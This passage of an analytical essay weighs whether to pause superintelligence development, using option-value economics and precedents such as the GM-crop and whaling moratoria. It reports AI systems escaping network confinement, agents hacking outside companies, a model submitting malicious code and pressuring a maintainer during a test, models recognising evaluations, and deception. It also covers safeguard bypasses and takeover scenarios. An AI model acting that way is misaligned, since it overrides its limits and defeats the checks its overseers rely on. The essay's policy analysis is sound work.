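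European governments faced a smaller version of this problem with genetically modified crops. In 1998 the European Union began a de facto moratorium on them, and Wesseler's *Environmental benefits and costs of transgenic crops* names environmental concern as one of the main reasons. Critics feared that modified genes would spread to wild plants and that weeds would become resistant to weedkillers. But the crops could also reduce farmers' use of harmful sprays, some of which do lasting damage to health and wildlife. Hanson's *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens* concludes that both introducing the crops and not introducing them are irreversible decisions.

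Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, asked whether the moratorium was justified for beet that tolerates weedkillers. They could estimate W, the crop's reversible benefits to farmers, and R, its irreversible benefits from less spraying. They had no good estimate of I, its irreversible costs. Their rule was to release the crop only if

W > h × (I − R)

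where h is a hurdle rate greater than 1, the same kind of multiplier as in Pindyck's model. They estimated it from the ups and downs of sugar-beet profits between 1973 and 1995. Rearranging the rule gives the largest irreversible cost that the European Union should tolerate:

I* = R + W/h

For the Union as a whole, W was €199 per hectare a year, R was €1.59 and h was 1.67, so I* was about €121. Across all the land that would grow the crop, I* totalled €103 million a year, or about €1 per household. The moratorium was therefore justified if the average household valued the irreversible costs at about €1 a year or more. Under the moratorium, farmers were forgoing benefits of about €169 million a year.

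Demont and colleagues did not measure whether households valued the costs that highly. In 2003 they thought it likely, given how reluctant Europeans were to accept modified crops. But in their chapter with the example of the farmer, which uses the same figures, they note that €121 is 76 times the irreversible benefit from less spraying, and they doubt that the environmental costs could be so much larger than environmental benefits of the same kind. A government can use the calculation to see how large the unknown cost would have to be, but it must still judge whether the cost is that large.

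The result also depends on the moratorium being reversible. Demont and colleagues assume that the European Union could lift it at almost any time, and the hurdle rate is above 1 only because the EU could still release the crop later. If refusing the crop in 1998 had meant refusing it forever, the hurdle rate would have been 1 and the tolerable cost would have risen from €121 to about €201 per hectare. A restriction that may become permanent therefore needs a larger expected harm to justify it than a reversible one.

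### Where the threshold breaks down

A similar threshold for superintelligence would be much harder to interpret, because the possible loss is extinction. In the crop formula, the irreversible cost is a yearly sum that people bear while the benefits continue forever, but extinction would end the benefits too.

One repair is to calculate the highest tolerable probability of extinction instead of the highest tolerable cost. If superintelligence would bring a gain of G and extinction a loss of L, the tolerable probability is roughly G/(h × L), where h is the hurdle rate. With the same hurdle rate of 1.67, it is about 6% if the loss is 10 times the gain, and about 0.06% if the loss is 1,000 times the gain. The result depends heavily on L, which is hard to estimate. A household can say what it would pay each year to protect wild plants, but there may be no sum for which it would accept its own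 certain death, and nobody can ask people who are not yet born. The hurdle rate is also a guess, because superintelligence has no record of past profits from which to estimate it.

Extinction also limits the value of waiting for information. In Narain and Fisher's model, a catastrophe reduces everyone's welfare to zero forever. Nobody can adjust afterwards, so there is no option value in waiting to learn that it has happened. Pindyck adds that the possibility of such a catastrophe has much the same effect as a higher discount rate, since people may not be around to enjoy later years.

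Prevention is still just as important. If people's choices affect the probability of the catastrophe, they can gain a great deal by lowering it. But the information they wait for has to come before the catastrophe, from safety research or weaker systems.

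## Estimating how hard each course would be to undo

In the earlier example, permanence lowered the value of building by 30 and the value of a ban by 70. Both figures assume that nobody could ever undo either step. Suppose instead that people had an even chance of shutting down an unsafe superintelligence without loss. Building now would be worth 55 instead of 40, and waiting for the perfect test, worth 70, would have an advantage of 15 instead of 30. Or suppose that people had only an even chance of lifting a pause once a system passed the test. Waiting would then be worth 35, less than the 40 from building now. The comparison therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how hard each course would be to undo.

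### Ways in which building could be final

Extinction is the only outcome that leaves nobody to attempt a reversal. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a system whose goals conflict with what people want would kill everyone, so humanity might survive without being in charge.

Survivors who had lost control to a superintelligence might regain it if the system made a mistake, or if its goals did not require keeping them out of power. But a system far better than people at planning would probably foresee any attempt, so their chances shrink as its advantage grows.

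A small group might also keep full control of a superintelligence and use it to rule everyone else. Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died, the officers changed sides or the soldiers refused to fire. Obedient machines could replace the officers and soldiers, and medicine might keep the ruler alive. The philosopher William MacAskill's Forethought article *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a longer paper, lists institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings among the developments that could fix the future's course. MacAskill thinks a number of these developments, none of which requires an AI system to disobey anyone, are fairly likely within our lifetimes.

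The same list includes the widespread design of new beings and the ability to modify oneself in lasting ways. A generation that chose its successors' values could make its own views permanent, because the successors would not want to change them. This is a problem for Kolstad's test, under which an irreversibility matters only if it blocks a choice that someone would later want. Since the successors would not want the choice they had lost, we would have to ask what people would have wanted if their values had developed freely, and nobody could observe that.

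Some permanent outcomes are harmless. Nobody wants smallpox back, so it does not matter that its eradication is hard to reverse. If a superintelligence cured diseases and left people free, they would not miss the option of never having built it. Treating all the effects of building as irreversible losses therefore overstates the case for waiting. However, the world might settle for a decent arrangement when a much better one was possible, and comfortable people might never look for the better one.

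In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ in quality, will fall by about a third this century. Most of that fall would come from things other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. MacAskill is not confident that the events behind this estimate will happen. If the estimate is roughly right, testing only whether a system would kill or overpower people would miss most of the ways the future could become fixed. Whoever makes the choice would also need to know who would control the system and whether anyone could remove them. A pause would not avoid this problem entirely, since power could also concentrate in the body that enforced it.

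### Steps that developers can still take back

AI companies can still withdraw much of what they have built so far, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, and three days later the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

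The withdrawal was possible because users reached the models through servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Users had also had only three days to come to depend on them. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, cannot recall the copies, and nobody can make researchers forget a published method. Even safety research may be hard to take back. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares expect people studying today's language models would learn enough to build much more efficient systems long before they learned enough to make them safe.

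Training should be easy to undo by stopping the run and deleting the result, but only if the system has stayed where the developer put it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filter and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The access was limited, and the company stopped the run. If a much more capable system got out in the same way, it might copy itself to other computers, and deleting the original would then achieve little.

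Keeping training reversible takes extra computing. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a monitoring system for its most capable models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the flagged activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

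To take every reversible step and stop just before the first irreversible one, developers would have to recognise the last reversible step before taking it. Bostrom points out that superintelligence may arrive through a continuous process of advances and deployments, with no single moment of launch, which would make that step hard to identify. OpenAI's September incident shows that a developer can be wrong about a much simpler boundary.

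### The industrial revolution objection

Some opponents of delay object that this reasoning would justify delaying almost every large change. They argue that every action is irreversible in some sense, and that large changes are usually harder to reverse than small ones. If eighteenth-century governments had followed the same reasoning, they add, those governments would have delayed the industrial revolution and most of the later gains in health and wealth.

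Option value does not support a general rule of delaying large changes. The industrial revolution, for example, was a poor candidate for delay. It happened in many separate steps over several generations, and people could correct some of the worst harms afterwards. Britain passed its first effective restrictions on child labour in textile mills in 1833 and a Clean Air Act in 1956. The build-up of carbon dioxide was much harder to reverse, but nobody in 1780 had the science to foresee it, and Svante Arrhenius did not calculate how much it might warm the planet until 1896. A delay of 10 or 20 years would have prolonged poverty and taught people almost nothing about the main irreversible harm.

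If people could later repair 90% of the harm from an unsafe outcome, the advantage of waiting for the perfect test over building now would fall from 30 to 3. If delay caused a loss greater than 3, building now would be the better choice.

A supporter of caution might add that people in 1780 could not have known how well things would turn out, so the good result does not prove that caution would have been a mistake. That is fair, but the objectors can reply that people facing a new technology often imagine disasters that never happen. The formula can't correct a bad estimate of the danger, so if people in 1780 had entered such fears as probabilities, the result would have favored waiting.

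The disagreement is then about whether superintelligence would arrive through many correctable steps, as steam power did, or would include at least one step that nobody could correct. AI companies have corrected most of their visible mistakes so far. Yudkowsky and Soares think the move to superintelligence will be different because people will have to get it right on the first attempt. If they are wrong about that, the industrial revolution is a good comparison, and there is much less special reason to wait.

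### How a short moratorium could become permanent

Bostrom describes several ways a halt could outlast its purpose, one of which is stigma. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it was adopted because a mass movement had turned people against the very idea of superintelligence, rather than for technical reasons. This is awkward for campaigners, because the public anger that gets a pause adopted could later stop politicians from lifting it.

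A tightly enforced global ban would be hard to undo for different reasons. When only some countries prohibit a technology, they can look at the others to see what they are missing or have avoided. Under the complete prohibition that worries Bostrom, no country could make that comparison. There would also be no rival to fear and, eventually, few people with recent experience of building advanced AI.

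Decision-makers might also keep postponing. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge. People often give the next few minutes or days far more weight than later ones, a habit economists call hyperbolic discounting. Suppose launching a superintelligence brings fear and disruption worth −10 on the day and benefits worth 12 afterwards, and officials give everything after today half weight. Launching today is worth −10 + 6 = −4 to them, while planning to launch tomorrow is worth −5 + 6 = 1. They therefore plan to launch tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, the same calculation leads them to postpone again.

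This can happen even if nobody is inconsistent. Suppose the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. They can expect to live for decades, so they may reasonably prefer to wait that long for a safer system. By the time that wait ends, their successors prefer to wait for the same reason, so nobody ever builds the system.

Bostrom thinks competition between developers or countries would probably prevent this kind of endless delay. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over timing. His assumption about who decides is also questionable, because the presidents of the United States and China are both over 70, and in many democracies older people vote at higher rates than younger people.

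The longer a pause lasts, the more dangerous it may be to lift. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers could make a sudden leap when it ends. Cautious officials who foresaw this would have a reason to extend the pause, which would make the eventual leap larger. A halt that also covered chips and algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would reduce this problem, but it would require global control thorough enough to leave nowhere for development to continue.

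How likely a halt is to become permanent depends partly on who imposes it. A leading developer's own pause is the least likely to become permanent, because it ends when rivals catch up unless they agree to stop too, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. A government can keep a national moratorium going for longer, and may keep it too long, though competition from abroad gives it a reason to lift it. If the moratorium exempts national security, development may move to the military. An international prohibition could prevent both foreign competition and military development, but for the same reason it is the most likely to become permanent.

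As a milder alternative, Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. He gives no probabilities for any of these routes, and his arguments show only that entrenchment is possible. Earlier moratoria give some idea of how often entrenchment happens.

### The record of earlier halts

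| Halt | Began | Main concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | Altered microbes might spread disease | Scientists resumed most of the work in 1975, under safeguards |
| US funding for some gain-of-function research | 2014 | Laboratory accidents | Funding resumed in 2017 |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | 1973 | Sonic booms | A president ordered repeal in 2025 |
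| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1963 | Radioactive fallout | Still banned |
| Cloning to produce a child | 1997 onwards | Safety and human dignity | Still banned in many countries |
| Commercial whaling | 1986 | Collapsing whale populations | Still banned |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the best precedent for a pause that works as planned. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. In February 1975, researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The people who led the moratorium wanted to do the research, and they could test and improve the safeguards in ordinary laboratories.

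The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled dangerous microbes. Such experiments can make a virus more harmful or more transmissible. The government resumed funding in December 2017 with a new review process. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research, so lifting a halt does not always settle the dispute behind it.

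The supersonic rule shows how slow repeal can be. It limited the speed of civil aircraft over land, not the noise people heard on the ground, so it applied even to quieter designs. In June 2025, Trump directed the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the rule, 52 years after the agency adopted it, which made it effectively permanent for someone who was 40 in 1973.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a temporary halt to nuclear testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States followed. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. Any party can leave with three months' notice, but none has done so in more than 60 years, perhaps because governments could still test underground and so had little reason to leave.

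Governments began to ban human cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. A US advisory commission proposed a ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it, but Congress never passed one. Britain and many other countries adopted bans with no end date. These bans have faced little pressure for repeal, because cloning remains unsafe and few people want it.

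Whaling is the clearest case of entrenchment among the six, because the moratorium on commercial whaling outlived the scientific uncertainty that had helped to justify it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season and promised to consider new limits by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method for setting quotas, and the chair of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 when the commission did not adopt it. The commission accepted the method the following year but has never used it to permit commercial whaling. By then many member governments opposed whaling in principle, and changing the limits requires three quarters of the votes. Norway, which had objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

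Germany's nuclear phase-out matches Bostrom's fear even more closely. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut down its oldest nuclear reactors for what it said would be three months. That summer it passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Operators have been dismantling them, so a later government could not bring them back just by repealing the law.

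The original intention was a poor guide to how long these halts lasted. The whaling and German moratoria were meant to be temporary but lasted, while the supersonic rule had no end date and is being repealed. Demand seems to matter more. Scientists were eager to resume genetic research, and most countries could do without whale meat or cloned children. Demand for superintelligence would probably be strong, which makes a permanent halt less likely. But supporters of an AI ban want the international enforcement and moral disapproval that helped preserve the whaling moratorium.

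### The AI halts of 2026

AI companies have recently paused some of their own work for short periods on several occasions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did this after its agents accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, so not all the work resumed when the pause ended.

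After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. IANS reports that OpenAI would resume only after verifying that it had closed the gap and completing further security testing. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, the company resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

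The government-imposed withdrawal of Anthropic's models was also brief, lasting 19 days. It began because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

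These episodes are some evidence that not every halt in AI will drag on. They also weaken another of Bostrom's worries, that pausing too early will make people less willing to pause again. OpenAI paused twice within three months, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

These pauses are much weaker evidence about a long international halt. Each one affected a single company, whose rivals carried on and whose revenue depended on returning to work. Each also ended with a specific repair, such as closing a gap in a filter, and nobody knows of a similar repair that would make superintelligence safe. A quick restart also doesn't prove that the problem was solved. KSL reported that three weeks after OpenAI resumed, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found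 several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

### How far the record can support an estimate

Three of the six halts in the table have lasted, but this is weak evidence of how likely a pause on superintelligence is to become permanent. Even if the six were a random sample of similar cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that last would run from about 12% to 88%.

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the whaling moratorium because it has lasted, and they forget most of the short administrative halts that ended quietly. Writers also choose examples that suit their argument. Adding Germany's reactors would raise the count of lasting halts to four out of seven, and also adding the European moratorium on genetically modified crops, which ended in 2004, would make it four out of eight. The outcomes can change too. At the start of 2025, the supersonic rule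 would have counted as lasting, and the whaling commission could still lift its moratorium.

One of the six cases, the test ban treaty, was meant to last, so it cannot be used to estimate how often temporary halts become permanent. Also, none of the six technologies offered benefits or posed risks on the scale that people expect from superintelligence.

These limits matter because the estimate can change the decision. In the example with the perfect test and no loss from delay, waiting is better than building now only if the pause has less than about a 43% chance of becoming permanent. The record is consistent with chances well above and well below that threshold. The evidence still justifies distinguishing between kinds of pause. The risk of permanence seems small for one developer's pause of a few weeks, but for a global prohibition with broad moral support and no end date, it is large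 enough to affect the decision.

### A ban with a price and an extinction without one

A ban could usually be repealed, but supporters of repeal would have to win a political fight, and developers would have to train new engineers and perhaps rebuild chip factories. If these burdens reduce the benefit of building by c, and a perfect test arrives while the ban is in force, the ban is worth 0.7 × (100 − c) in the running example. It is worth 56 if c is 20, and no more than building now if c is about 43. If c is 100 or more, nobody would have reason to repeal the ban, so it would be permanent in practice. Extinction could not be undone with any amount of effort, because nobody would be left to try.

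The size of the possible loss also matters. If an unsafe system is worth −1,000 instead of −100, even a ban that nobody could ever repeal is better than building now, so someone who expects a loss that large can accept a high risk of entrenchment. But if the danger is moderate, the choice between a ban and building now can depend on how hard the ban would be to repeal.

Repealing a ban would come too late for patients who had already died. But the harm from a mistaken ban grows year by year, so people who notice the mistake can stop it from growing further, whereas an extinction would leave nothing to save.

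People can correct a mistaken ban only if they notice the mistake, however. Nobody can name the patients whom an unbuilt superintelligence would have cured, in the way that they can identify the victims of a failed technology, so the pressure for repeal may be weak even when the case for it is strong. A ban also tends to become harder to undo with time. After ten years, many of the engineers who had worked on advanced AI would still be available, but after fifty almost all of them would have retired or died, and their successors would have to relearn the work from documents.

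## Estimating what waiting would teach

The quasi-option value of a pause depends on what people would learn during it, and on how they would find it out.

Independent learning comes with time or research, whether or not anyone takes the risky step. Learning by doing requires people to take at least part of that step. Fisher and Hanemann drew this distinction in reply to Freeman. They accepted that learning by doing strengthens the case for some development, but thought the strength of this argument depended in practice on whether getting the information requires development and, if so, how much.

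An oil company can find out whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling exploratory wells, but a biologist can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann thought most land-use decisions resembled the forest case, because the main uncertainty was about environmental harm or the benefits of preservation. They also noted that somebody has to organise and pay for the research. Likewise, a pause on AI would not produce safety research just by lasting longer.

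Freeman assumed that any amount of development reveals everything. In that case the company learns as much from one exploratory well as from a hundred, so it should drill one and then decide. If each further well adds information, it may be worth drilling more before deciding.

Superintelligence fits neither example neatly. As with the forest, people are mainly uncertain about harm, but the harm would come from a system nobody has built, so they cannot examine it as the biologist examines the plants.

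### Harms that time reveals

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes an economic case for going slowly that relies on independent learning. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

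Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but it looks less likely the longer none occurs. If μ is the current probability that one is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, μ changes at the rate

−λμ(1 − μ)

In their example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

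The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and usually speeding up later. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and that damages would be one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Faster improvement makes slower adoption better, because a more powerful technology does more damage and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

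In this model, people learn at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they concede that early adoption might teach people more. The assumption is reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, which people can already study in existing systems, but much less so for superintelligence. If nobody has built a superintelligence, 20 years without a disaster is no evidence that one would be safe.

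Their figure of 40 to 60 years is therefore a poor guide to how long a pause on superintelligence should last. It describes a gradual rollout in which some sectors are already using the technology and the economy survives the disaster.

### Harms that appear only in use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harms only by using AI. In each of two periods, full adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also does damage d. The damage is larger than the benefit, so nobody would knowingly adopt harmful AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this after the first period equals the level of adoption, which ranges from zero (no adoption) to one (full adoption).

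Suppose that people can withdraw AI if they find that it is harmful. Adopting it fully at first is then worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where μ is the initial probability that AI is harmful and δ is the weight on the second period. This is above zero if μ is less than (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs give a plus.) If b is 1, d is 3 and δ is 0.9, people should adopt AI fully as long as the chance that it is harmful is below about 49%. If they could learn nothing, the limit would be 33%.

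With the same numbers, Gans's model gives these levels of adoption in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Full | Full | 78% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 60% | None | None | None |

If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious, because the optimist does not want to be stuck with a harmful technology. But it makes a mild pessimist more willing to adopt. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 35% would never adopt AI if learning were impossible, but will accept being stuck with some of it to find out whether it is harmful.

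That last result does not carry over well to superintelligence. Gans's model makes damage proportional to adoption, so 46% adoption does 46% of the damage, but a single superintelligence that escaped control might do all of it. Gans is mostly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, and notes that fears of catastrophe are mainly about artificial general intelligence rather than present-day AI.

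Suppose the only choices are full adoption and none. At a 35% chance of harm, irreversible full adoption is worth −0.095 and no adoption is worth 0, so the mild pessimist should not adopt. Adopting fully would reveal whether adoption is harmful, but too late for anyone to act on the answer.

People can learn a great deal from systems that developers can withdraw, as Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. Learning by doing is therefore a good reason to release such systems, but a much weaker reason to take a step that nobody can undo.

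### Limiting the speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning that comes both from scaling up a technology and from the passage of time. Some information requires both. For example, a side effect of a powerful system might appear only after people had used it for several years, so neither a long study of weak systems nor a short trial of a strong one would reveal it.

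One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap when the evidence is good and leaves it unchanged when the evidence is bad. The proposal comes from a model in which developers cannot scale back down, so the cap never falls.

The regulator faces a firm that may know more than it does, and that gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap gives the best guarantee against the worst case, whatever the firm knows and however skewed its incentives are in this direction. The cap stops the firm from going too fast but lets it go slower. If the firm does go slower, it has probably seen a reason for caution, which should worry society at least as much as it worries the firm.

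They also prove that, when there is a finite number of technology levels, this is the only policy that both has that guarantee and is one a regulator would still have good reason to follow later. A pause is a speed limit of zero. Under this policy the regulator would keep that limit only while the evidence justified it, whereas a permanent ban would entrench it whatever people learned.

The theorems do not give the right speed for AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. They say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by scaling up. They wrote this in June 2026, two months before OpenAI announced that it had paused some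 of its training after its agents hacked another company.

### Whether researchers need the real system

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that harms become harder to mitigate as the technology scales up. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a highly capable system.

Bostrom argues that before researchers have the real system, they can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they do not know which algorithms will matter. Once they have it, they can run it under constraints, raise its capabilities slowly while looking for failures, and use it to help with their research. He calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall".

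He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. For several years after that, the pace would be similar to the pace before the system existed, and then it would become very slow. If he is right, a pause just after developers have the system would teach much more than an equally long pause now. In some of his scenarios, developers should even hurry to reach that point. But he bases these stages on general reasoning, not on measured rates of progress.

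Dean Ball, who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, makes a stronger claim. In his debate with Tegmark, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, Ball said that nobody can learn from speculative research whether superintelligence is safe, and that researchers "have to actually build the thing to some extent" and study it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, he said, only an officially approved group could do this, and its monopoly might be dangerous too.

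If Ball is right, people would learn little about the safety of superintelligence during a complete halt. But his case depends on how much "to some extent" means. An exploratory well does only a small fraction of the damage of an oil field. The AI equivalent would be a prototype capable enough to be informative, but weak enough or well enough confined to be safe.

Suppose that such a prototype would reveal for certain whether the full system was safe. In the running example, the system has a 30% chance of being unsafe. If an unsafe prototype had a 10% chance of escaping and doing the full damage, building the prototype first would be worth 70 − 3 = 67, compared with 40 for building the full system now.

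The prototype can be a good choice even when the stakes are much higher. If an unsafe system is worth −1,000, building the prototype is worth 70 − 30 = 40. The earlier imperfect test, which wrongly passed 20% of unsafe systems, is worth only 3 at those stakes. A dangerous experiment with a clear result can therefore be better than a safe one that is often wrong.

This result depends on the chance that the prototype escapes. At about 23%, the prototype is worth nothing, and above that it would be better never to build it. Nobody knows what the chance would be for a system close to superintelligence. OpenAI failed to confine a much less capable agent in September 2026.

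### What people could study during a pause

Tegmark replied to Ball that AI companies should have to satisfy independent experts before releasing a powerful system, as drug companies do. This proposal specifies who should judge the evidence, but not how anyone would get it. A clinical trial is a form of learning by doing, because volunteers take the drug. Regulators accept the risk because few people take the drug and the trial can be stopped.

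Ball's example from aviation is more useful to supporters of a pause. He pointed out that regulators set standards for a plane's parts, such as the materials in the turbines, rather than requiring the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. If researchers could divide the safety of a superintelligence into separate properties, they could test some of them before anyone built the whole system. But engineers understand how the parts of a plane work together, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI.

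Researchers could also study existing models. Gans thinks laboratory results are most useful when a technology works much the same way outside the laboratory. They are less reliable when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, AI that writes essays might demotivate students at first but later give them better personal tutoring, and a short trial would show only the first effect.

With superintelligence, the system's behavior might also change as it became more capable. Testing a model that is too weak to deceive its testers reveals little about how a stronger one would behave.

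Theory could help researchers decide which findings would still hold for stronger systems. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a partial understanding of today's models would make AI more efficient before it made AI safe, some of this research would bring the dangerous step closer, and so would not be fully independent learning.

A pause might also give researchers time to develop other designs. Gans notes that companies and scientists concentrate on a few AI architectures, and that it may be too late to switch to a safer one by the time harm appears. He compares this to nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactors more than safety or efficiency did. Public funding for neglected designs could give regulators more options, and it could start with or without a pause.

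Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's scientists could use the extra time well enough, because they think the scientific community relies too much on trial and error. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they propose waiting for researchers enhanced by biotechnology. These researchers would never predict that an engineering project would finish on time and within budget unless it would, and they would not commit to a mistaken scientific theory even if everyone around them believed it.

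This plan does not require building a more capable AI, so it avoids Ball's objection if the new researchers can solve the problem without one. It would probably be slow. Someone born in 2030 after genetic enhancement would be only 30 in 2060. A treatment for adults would be quicker if anyone could develop one.

People could check part of the claim by asking the enhanced researchers to predict the results of ordinary engineering projects. But engineers have built bridges for thousands of years, so someone who is always right about bridges might still be wrong about superintelligence. Enhancement might also be hard to undo, like the other ways of designing new beings that worry MacAskill.

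### Letting tests decide when to launch

Bostrom also considers what would happen if developers used test results to decide when to launch, instead of choosing a date in advance. In his model, when the system first exists, its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Researchers then make it safer, running a new test each time they reduce the remaining risk by another 20%. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 5% risk has a 5% chance of failing.

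Even without any safety work between tests, passing one test would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20%, passing a second would lower it to 12%, and passing a third to 9%. Failing the first test would raise the average to 80%.

These tests are good at finding terrible systems, but Bostrom points out that they usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even ten passes in a row would be only about three times as likely with a 10% risk as with a 20% risk. Someone who would accept a 10% risk but not a 20% risk would learn little from a pass.

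The best policy in the model is to launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests and to wait longer if it keeps failing them. Testing sometimes shortens the expected wait and sometimes reduces the risk at launch, compared with having no tests. The gains are small in percentage terms, which Bostrom attributes partly to assuming that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

The model also treats a system's test results as independent once the system's level of risk is known. If 20% of unsafe systems passed each of two independent tests, only 4% would pass both. But an unsafe system that could recognise tests and behave well during them might pass every one, however many its developers ran.

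### How informative tests are in late 2026

Today's models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

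This makes the model's good behaviour weaker evidence of how it would behave when it did not suspect a test, although it does not prove that the model behaved better because it suspected one. If unsafe models learn to recognise tests, a test that is useful now could become too weak to change any decision, like the earlier one that passed 80% of unsafe systems.

Developers also monitor models during use, typically by having another AI agent review a model's actions and written reasoning. AISI found that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

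One of the institute's own tests went wrong in July 2026. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When they asked the model separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so relying on its opinion alone would have misled them. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much safer they are. The incident is also a warning for anyone who plans to build a powerful prototype and then test it, because the test itself reached people outside the laboratory.

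A failed test is usually more trustworthy than a passed one, because a dangerous system that suspects it is being tested may have a reason to behave well, while a safe system has no obvious reason to behave badly. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

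OpenAI's decision is good evidence that tests can find serious faults and that a developer will sometimes act on them. It is weaker evidence about what governments would do if they had to decide whether to have superintelligence at all, because it involved one model at a company that could release another. Developers who keep retraining a model until it passes a test may also teach it to pass without making it safer.

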